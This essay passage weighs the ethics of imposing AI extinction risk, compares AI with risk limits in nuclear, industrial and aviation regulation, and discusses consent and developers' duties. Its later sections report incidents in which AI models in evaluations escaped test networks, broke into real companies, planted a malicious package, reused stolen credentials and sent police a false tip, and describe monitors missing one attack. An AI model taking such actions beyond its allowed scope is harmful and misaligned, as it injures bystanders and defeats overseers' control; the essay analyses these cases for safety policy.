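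Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. He guesses, without survey data, that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. A supporter of early launch could reply that these people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström calls it paternalism to impose a large risk of death on them for that reason.

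Many people also care about what happens to others. Bostrom points out that an old woman might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out. A wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out like this, because hardly anyone wants the opposite. Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote his reply, would gain more from an early launch than most younger people, yet he opposes one partly because he cares about future generations.

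Bostrom agreed with readers who raised this point that people have such preferences, but said they belong in a separate analysis he had put off, on how to minimise the risk of extinction. But even a modest concern for the future changes the recommendation a great deal. In the basic example, building superintelligence after nine years is best for people now alive and carries a 32% risk of extinction. Waiting 22 years would halve the risk to 16% and reduce their life expectancy by about a tenth, from 774 years to 694. Someone who would give up a tenth of a very long life to halve the chance that humanity ends should prefer the longer wait.

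### How large do experts think the risk is?

Most published estimates of the risk are far below 97%, so in the simplest model it hardly matters whether the risk is 10% or 30%. The difference matters more in the model with delay. If the risk falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's basic formula recommends launching immediately whenever the starting risk is below 32%. That includes a risk of 10%, and Evan Hubinger thinks the risk over the next decade is above 10%.

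Others have recently given similar or higher figures. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position", though he has not settled on an estimate of his own. He admits that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what it would require of him. He wonders whether, if he came to believe that figure, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

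Some warnings are about losing control of AI rather than extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. People could survive losing control, and Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Using Christiano's risk as x in the formula would therefore overstate the danger of death.

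Older figures raise the same difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". TeamDay reports Amodei's estimate as a 25% risk of extinction, which is a narrower and worse outcome. The 2025 paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

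Sceptics doubt the reasoning behind such numbers. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability. He complains that people who warn of extinction name "AI" as the hazard without defining it precisely, and he considers more mundane harms much more likely. He also notes that the latest warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. The timing is a reason to check the warnings carefully, but they could be true whatever the companies' motives.

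*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI. Its title refers to the idea that a capable AI would seek resources and resist being switched off whatever its final goal, because both would help it achieve almost anything. If the danger is small, problems such as poverty and climate change deserve relatively more attention.

People doubt that AI will kill everyone for different reasons, and the reason affects the surgery comparison. Someone who thinks AI will never be powerful enough to do so should also doubt that it will cure ageing, so both the danger and the reason for accepting it shrink. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is possible but would not seek power can still expect the cure with less danger, which strengthens Bostrom's case for launching.

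No estimate on either side resembles the figure a surgeon gives a patient, which draws on the results of a great many earlier operations.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on AI safety with OpenAI. In it he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name comes from the scholar of legend who traded his soul for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

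The 2% risk that Aaronson would accept is 20,000 micromorts for every person on Earth. It is far below the limits in Bostrom's models, even though Aaronson is also enthusiastic about what AI could do. One reason may be that he was weighing the risk against the knowledge AI could bring, not against longer lives.

Häggström describes the 2% more broadly, as the risk at which Aaronson would begin to see a good enough reason to halt AI development. In Häggström's account, Aaronson also hopes that AI will save people from other threats. On either reading, the 2% is a total risk to be weighed against a very large benefit from AI as a whole, not a risk to be accepted for each small step towards that benefit. A company that accepted a 2% risk for its next chatbot would be using the whole allowance for a slightly better product, and its competitors could claim the same allowance for theirs.

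If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk after 35 releases would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. To keep the total at 2%, the risk from each release would have to be about 1 in 1,700. Several companies releasing new models every few months could reach 35 releases within a few years.

The 51% figure is correct only if each release carries an independent risk. The total risk would stay at 2%, however many models followed, if the only uncertainty were whether AI of this general kind would ever turn against people and any dangerous model would show it immediately. Surviving the first release would then show that the later ones were safe too. Real releases probably fall somewhere in between. Safe experience with one model is some evidence that the next is safe, but weaker evidence if the next can do things the earlier one could not.

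Häggström declines to name a Faust parameter, but he doesn't demand zero risk, because even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He would ignore a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but one in a million, which means 8,000 expected deaths, troubles him. He judges the present risk from AI to be in double-digit percentages, well above what he would accept. Because others dispute that judgement, he wants developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

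### A precedent from 1945

People have taken a risk with everyone's life at least once before. Häggström recounts that some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared the first nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of them thought this very unlikely. Three physicists studied the question further, and in a 1946 report they agreed that ignition seemed very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". By then the project had exploded the bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945.

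Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model. The company released GPT-4 after concluding that it was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, though it said the risks needed further research.

Neither decision led to disaster, but that does not show that either was reasonable. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to criticise the physicists, so anyone who can look back on such a gamble will find that it succeeded. The Trinity test is therefore a precedent for taking this kind of risk without asking the public, but it does not justify doing so.

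The physicists' question was also easier to settle. It concerned how atomic nuclei behave in air, and scientists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4 applied only to that model, so the question comes up again with each more capable one.

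## How much imposed risk do other industries allow, and can AI use their limits?

Regulators of other dangerous industries have had to decide in advance how much risk to permit, sometimes for accidents that had never happened. Many use a risk threshold, a stated probability and severity of harm above which they do not allow an activity.

Britain's thresholds go back to a public inquiry into a nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power, as HSE later recalled. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applied the same approach to industry in general. HSE sorts risks into three regions:

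- **Unacceptable** risks are too high whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons.
- **Tolerable** risks are ones that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable** risks are so low that HSE would not usually ask for more.

The table gives HSE's boundaries. The nuclear figures come from *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The aviation figure is a US standard that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

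| Harm | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Accident killing 50 or more at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | none stated |
| Radiation accident killing 100 or more at a nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
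| Failure that stops an aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | none stated |

The limit for the public equals 100 micromorts a year. Road traffic exposes the average American to about 115, so a British factory that imposed as much risk on each of its neighbours would exceed the limit. An AI company that promises to be no more dangerous than driving is therefore asking for more than HSE would normally allow an industry to impose.

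In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a safety goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. That risk was then about 500 micromorts a year, so the goal for prompt deaths was about half a micromort a year. People who defend AI by comparing it with driving usually ask the public to accept a risk similar to that of driving, whereas the NRC set its goal a thousand times below the everyday risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the NRC also compared nuclear power with coal, and Hansson accepts this kind of comparison between competing ways to generate electricity.

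Most industries stay well below the limits. HSE wrote that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one in 21,000 construction workers died at work, as did about one in 13,000 workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing. The public's yearly risk from gas was about one in 1.5 million.

### Stricter limits for people who did not choose the risk

HSE set the upper limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers, reasoning that the public has the risk imposed on it "in the wider interest of society". American radiation rules have a wider gap, with a yearly dose limit of 50 millisieverts for workers and 1 for the public. These factors of 10 and 50 are far smaller than the 1,000 that Starr estimated. HSE uses the same lower boundary for both groups, treating a risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable.

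*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes Starr's proposal for an upper bound on the risk from nuclear power, equal to the normally accepted risks of routine living, about one death per 10,000 people a year. He did not ask regulators to apply anything like a factor of 1,000. HSE sets the same limit for the public as Starr proposed.

The factor of ten between HSE's risk limits for workers and for the public reflects more than workers' choice to take the risk. Workers also get wages, training and protective equipment, and most of them are healthy adults, while a factory's neighbours include children and hospital patients. HSE presented the factor as a judgement and did not derive it from evidence about consent.

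Regulators can also be strict about risks that people choose. Airline passengers choose to fly, yet aviation has one of the tightest standards in the table, perhaps because passengers can do nothing to protect themselves after take-off. In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay on the English coast. Britain then required commercial providers of some adventure activities to hold a licence, although few people had died in such activities. HSE explained that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that offer challenging activities to young people. This fits Sunstein's view that a person's choice to do something risky, such as climbing, is no reason to stop checking that the equipment is safe.

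### Accidents that kill many people

HSE based its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths on a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining danger just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political decision about one place. HSE warned that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

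HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, extended the limit to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. An accident that kills 100 people could then happen at most once in 10,000 years, and one that kills 500 at most once in 50,000. Multiplying deaths by frequency always gives 0.01 a year, so the rule gives catastrophes no extra weight beyond their number of deaths. ONR's limit for 100 deaths is ten times stricter, at once in 100,000 years, and it counts people who die of radiation long after the accident.

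Limits in other countries differ by much more. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so similar limits in several industries are weaker evidence of a considered public judgement than they appear.

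If HSE's proportional rule were extended to a superintelligence that could kill all eight billion people, it would allow at most a 1 in 800 billion chance of that happening each year. If a company released one model a year with Häggström's one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the risk to each person would be at the boundary of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, but that chance would be 800,000 times the extended limit.

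The extrapolation goes far beyond what HSE intended. It also treats extinction as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. HSE thought that society rejects some risks because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", which would leave no permissible probability. The higher estimates of AI risk exceed all of these limits. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, which is 100 times HSE's limit for an individual member of the public, even before allowing for the deaths happening together.

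### The duty to go below the limit

Once a company has met a limit, the limit gives it no reason to become safer. British law therefore adds a duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The withdrawn HSE guidance turned this into two questions for the company: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it?

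The duty favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison does. The guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Suppose a chemical plant could prevent one expected death by fitting an £8 million valve. Learned Hand's formula would not require the valve, because it costs almost five times as much as it saves. The guidance reported a suggestion that operators should spend up to ten times the benefit when a risk is close to the unacceptable level. On that basis, the plant would have to fit the valve if its risk were that high, but might not if the risk were only just above the broadly acceptable level.

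HSE also starts by requiring good practice, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if people use it only briefly. This approach could suit AI, because a regulator doesn't need to calculate the probability of disaster before asking why a company lacks a safeguard that its competitors use. HSE adds that there may be no good practice to follow for new hazards, and AI companies often face this problem.

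Regulators are now reconsidering the duty in the nuclear industry, where it has been most prominent. In the United States it has applied alongside dose limits for 50 years, according to Fortune (2026). On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing the American version, "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the dose limits. AIP, a physics organisation, reported that the Department of Energy had already removed that version from its own rules. UK Parliament records show that the British government promised an expert panel on the use of the tolerability framework in nuclear regulation. The government also planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

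ONR's draft keeps the legal duty but tells inspectors not to seek improvements once a risk is below the lower boundary. ONR (2026) says it would not normally spend resources on risks that low, even if they could be reduced further. It also proposes to raise the dose below which it disregards radiation exposure to people outside a nuclear site, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who have called ALARP vague and blamed it for excessive caution and less innovation. Anyone who wants AI to meet "nuclear standards" therefore has to say which version, because the upper limits have changed much less than the duty to go below them.

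### Can anyone set a risk limit for AI?

If AI is part of a machine that already has a risk limit, it should meet that limit. A crash is just as dangerous to a passenger whether a neural network or a cracked bolt causes it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue this for military and other safety-critical systems, and see no reason to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They also reject average human performance as a standard for such systems, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

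General-purpose models have no comparable limit to adopt. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI governance has largely skipped the question "How safe is safe enough?", so developers and AI safety organisations have answered it themselves. They think that talk of an arms race and of speculative "existential" risks has led developers to tolerate more danger than older industries would. Talk of an arms race can have that effect, because it gives developers a reason to accept a risk now. But people who fear extinction often want developers to accept less risk, as Häggström does.

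Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the most developed case for stating limits openly. A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it writes down how much. For example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. A stated limit applies to the harm itself, and lets a company treat risks from cyberattacks and from weapons consistently. If the company sets the limit in advance, it can't wait for an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A regulator can also set a limit without prescribing particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

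Koessler and colleagues also describe serious difficulties, above all that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A strict limit might make the estimates worse, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to report a low number. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different outside experts estimate separate steps towards a disaster, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single expert controls the final figure. For now, they recommend that risk estimates inform decisions rather than determine them.

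Experts from AI companies, governments and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed whether AI could use other industries' risk limits at the AI Action Summit. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants saw two main obstacles: frontier AI is new and keeps changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and its uses are too varied to predict. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

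That reply is only partly convincing. Engineers could estimate the chance of a reactor accident from how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no similar record of how often a chatbot's advice would help a terrorist. AI systems can also run in far more copies than there are airliners. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a disastrous failure per hour, would have one such failure about every 330 years. If 100 million copies of an AI agent ran day and night at the same failure rate, there would be about 880 failures a year. An hourly limit that is strict for aviation would therefore allow hundreds of serious failures a year if a developer applied it to each copy of the agent.

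But a limit can be useful even when the risk is uncertain, because an estimate far from the limit does not have to be precise. If the estimated risk of extinction is near 1% a year, the estimate could be 50 times too high and the true risk would still be about twice HSE's limit for an individual. If the estimate is near one in 10,000, an error of that size could change whether a release is permissible. To show that today's models meet the British limit, a sceptic must therefore argue that the higher estimates overstate the risk by a factor of more than 100. Many sceptics believe this, but their objection is to the estimates of AI's risk and not to the use of a limit.

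Progress since 2024 has been slow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists open problems in stages of risk management including setting criteria and deciding which risks to accept. It also finds that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established methods, or may undermine them.

### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. According to the OECD, developers often set these thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking, and for acting autonomously. A company tests the model and, if it exceeds a threshold, adds protections or holds it back. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many people it will harm.

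Nuclear regulation offers some support for this approach. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells inspectors that they may concentrate on the hazard itself when the hazard is high or they are unsure of the risk. A dangerous AI ability is much like a stock of hazardous material. It may never hurt anybody, but the people in charge should contain it before they know exactly how an accident would happen.

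Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Suppose a society will let a model add at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack, and 50 people a year would seriously try to use the model for one. The model can then raise each person's chance of success by at most 2 in a million. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, this limit is ten times higher. The company would set its capability threshold at the test result it believes corresponds to this level of help.

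If 500 people would try to misuse a model instead of 50, the threshold for that same model has to be ten times stricter. The developer may have little idea which number is right. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know about their models while governments have intelligence about the people who might misuse them, so neither can do the whole calculation alone. A company that skips the calculation may set one of its thresholds at a much higher level of risk than another without noticing.

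European law relies on the same mixture. The AI Act first filters models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. It also requires risk management to consider both the severity and the probability of harm, as Koessler and colleagues note. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to define tiers of model capability for each serious risk. They may add estimates of risk, and must justify why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability of disaster, so two companies can follow it and tolerate quite different risks.

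### When every release adds only a little

AI could worsen many harms that existed before it. Fraudsters could already write convincing emails, and poisoners could already look up poisons in a library. Developers therefore often consider marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. This is reasonable, because withholding a model that helps poisoners no more than a library does would deprive other users of its benefits without protecting anyone. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI increases, but not for new ones, such as an AI escaping human control.

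The result then depends on the baseline, which could be the world without AI or the world with existing models, with or without the company's own. Koessler and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which baseline a company should use.

Suppose the chance of a certain kind of biological attack is 1% a year without AI. Five companies take turns releasing models until each has released four, and each release raises the chance by 0.09 percentage points. Every company promises that no release will add more than 0.1 points. The table shows how much risk a company would report, in percentage points, under each baseline.

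| Baseline | 1st release | 6th release | 20th release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models already available | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Competitors' models only | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| No AI | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1.80 |

When companies count every existing model in the baseline, all 20 releases pass, and the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2.8%. At 2.8% a year, the chance of at least one attack over ten years is about one in four, compared with about one in ten at 1%. If each company leaves its own earlier models out of the baseline, every company's second release breaks the promise. If the baseline is a world without AI, only the first release passes.

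A limit on relative increases would be even weaker. If each release could raise the existing risk by a tenth, 20 releases could take it from 1% to 6.7%, and each release could add more risk than the one before. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms for the related reason that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

The example assumes that the added risks accumulate. Often they will overlap, because someone who already has one capable model gains little from another that is equally good. But suppose that five companies each have a model that would raise the risk by one point, and that releasing all five would raise it no more than releasing one. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero if the others go ahead, even though the five releases together add one point. Koessler and colleagues fear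 that companies could behave recklessly in part because they expect their competitors to.

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 contained both a fixed baseline and a moving one. To judge whether a model gave novices meaningful help with biological weapons, OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021, so later models could not make the test easier to pass. But the framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is the weakest, because the competitor's reckless release would already have raised the overall risk.

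Regulators of older industries have faced similar problems. HSE assesses all of a company's chemical units at one location together, so the company cannot pass the test by counting one large plant as ten small ones. ONR tells inspectors to be cautious when an operator justifies a higher risk as temporary and then keeps extending it. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

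A limit on combined risk would work the same way for AI. If 20 releases together may add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an attack, each may add 0.025 on average, about a quarter of what each company allowed itself in the example. A company can apply such a limit to its own models by leaving them out of its baseline, but it can't apply one to the whole industry because it doesn't control how many models its competitors release.

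## What does a developer owe to users and to bystanders?

A developer decides how to test and release its own models, though not how many its competitors release. Its duty to the people those models affect depends partly on whether it can ask for their consent. It can tell users about a risk and let them refuse, but it can't ask every stranger its software might reach, so it has to protect strangers without relying on their consent.

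The rules for testing medicines offer a model for AI. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, point out that even at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely before testing its safety. Yet companies regularly test risky AI on people who don't know they are taking part. Millar and Heppner want companies to get better informed consent, keep existing safeguards in place during tests, and report harmful events more fully. They don't ask for randomised trials of AI or onerous tests of every product. Their rules would cover any technology that poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, including technology that causes harm while working as intended.

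### What users can agree to

Millar and Heppner give the example of an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. Researchers reduced the number of positive posts in some people's news feeds and negative posts in others', then measured the emotion in what those people wrote. When critics objected, the researchers replied that all the users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account.

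By Scanlon's standard, which asks whether people had a chance to choose under good conditions, users' agreement to Facebook's policy did not count as consent to its experiment on how posts affect mood. The policy told users nothing about the experiment, so they couldn't weigh it, and they couldn't refuse it without giving up their accounts. Facebook could have asked people to join a week-long study of how posts affect mood, with equally easy buttons for yes and no. Telling people exactly which posts would change might have spoiled the result, but a volunteer can agree to a study without knowing every detail.

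A warning can also be too vague to help. Tesla's owner's manual labels many automated driving features "beta", the software industry's word for a product that still needs testing by many users. Millar and Heppner doubt that drivers realise they are testing these features whenever they switch them on. A driver who does realise this can accept the risk for herself, but she can't accept it on behalf of a cyclist in the next lane.

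Before an accountant lets an AI agent answer clients' emails overnight, the developer should tell her what the agent can send without her approval, how often it makes serious mistakes in work like hers, and how to stop it. If most people click past this notice, the developer should restrict what the agent can send by default instead of writing a longer notice.

Users also need a real alternative. A company that adds AI to a product people already depend on should let them keep the old version on fair terms, and tell them they can. This duty has limits, since no company can maintain every old version forever. A start-up whose only product is a chatbot doesn't owe anyone a version without AI, because people who dislike it don't have to sign up.

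Disclosure protects children much less than it protects adults. Meta began studying Instagram's effects on its users in 2019 and kept the results secret until the whistleblower Frances Haugen released them in 2021. According to Millar and Heppner, 32% of teenage girls in the company's research said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. These answers don't prove that Instagram caused the distress, but they gave Meta a reason to investigate further and to warn parents, who can't consent on a child's behalf to a risk that only the company knows about.

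Developers should therefore build protection for children into the product. One useful step is to remove features that suggest abilities a system lacks, such as eyes that can't see or the label "friend", as van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) recommend for robots in *Acceptable Misalignment*. A child who thinks a chatbot is her friend may expect it to keep her secrets or notice when she is in danger. If a company can't tell which users are children, it can make the cautious settings the default and let adults change them.

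### Tests that reached other people's computers

In 2026, AI agents endangered bystanders during tests meant to make the agents safer. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

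Anthropic then checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three more break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, its model Claude had to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

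- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used the firm's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
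- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. According to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents, the model had first tried to abandon the exercise but had no way to do so. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

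The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The tip reported seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police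 a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The tip could have wasted detectives' time, given a grieving family false hope or put an innocent person under suspicion. It did none of this, because it was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip among several cases that the company judged to have had "minimal real-world impact". The police took it more seriously, saying in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that companies must take all necessary steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

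The tip did little damage, as Anthropic said, because a spam filter kept it away from detectives. PyPI's own security system removed the harmful package. Anthropic deserves little credit for either defence. A developer can't count on strangers having good defences, so it should also ask what its agent would have done to people without them.

### Containment

Medical trials put volunteers at risk to protect everyone who takes the medicine later, but a test of an AI agent can harm people who never volunteered. Developers still need to test what an agent can do before they release it to the public, and they also need to protect bystanders from the test.

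Millar and Heppner adapted their rule about keeping safeguards in place from medical ethics, where researchers must still provide the standard of care during an experiment. A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows what can happen without such a rule. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo fitted to the car, to avoid erratic behaviour while it tested its own software. The safety driver was distracted and didn't brake either. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

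The AI companies had also removed safeguards before their tests. They had a better reason than Uber, since a filter that blocks hacking makes it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. But Anthropic later found that the filters on its commercial model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the break-ins it reported in July. Uber relied on an attentive driver in place of the missing brakes, and Anthropic relied on a closed network in place of the missing filters, but neither company checked its remaining safeguard well enough. A developer that needs to remove a protection for a test should first show that something else will do the same job.

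A closed network may not be enough for the most capable models. OpenAI's models escaped from theirs by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company concluded isolation alone could not contain such models. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The fourth break-in suggests another inexpensive precaution, which is to give every agent a way to give up.

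Being able to stop a model in 35 seconds is useful only if someone notices the problem. Anthropic's agents worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, and the company found the break-ins weeks or months later. It has since tested whether its new monitors would have caught them. One kind, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic says another kind, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catches such behaviour.

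A developer also cannot assume that a model is safe because it passed its tests. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. When the company later simulated the PyPI situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet. Even so, a 30% failure rate is much too high for an agent that could reach other people's computers.

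### Telling the people affected

People can't change a stolen password or discard a false tip until they know about it. The table shows how long that took.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

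Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic found the tip. The police, who heard about the tip after 81 days, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know of the tip for the first 72 of those days, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than quicker notification. But the other nine days are hard to excuse, because Anthropic had contacted the first victims of the break-ins three days after identifying the incidents, and a police force needs very little explanation to delete one form.

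The people affected by an intrusion may have no way to find out about it unless the developer tells them. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. If a stolen database holds customers' details, those customers are bystanders too, and they will hear about the theft only if the developer tells the company and the company tells them.

A developer shouldn't wait for a full explanation before warning anyone, because early explanations can be wrong. In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but it withdrew that judgement in September. The models had seen considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic now thinks they interpreted it in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted relying too much on what Claude said it believed. The affected organisations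 could have changed their passwords in July whichever explanation was correct.

The first explanation was also more convenient for a company that sells the models, which is a reason to let outsiders investigate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, is investigating the four break-ins, and Anthropic has allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In November it invited METR and three other organisations to assess its safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Millar and Heppner want reports of harm partly so that someone can decide to end an experiment, but an assessor who can only publish findings cannot make that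 decision.

### Compensation

A hacked company spends hours checking its systems and replacing passwords. On Fletcher's account of one-sided risks, the developer should pay for those hours even if it took reasonable care, because the company posed no comparable danger to the developer. In July Anthropic wrote that it was working with the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, but did not mention payment.

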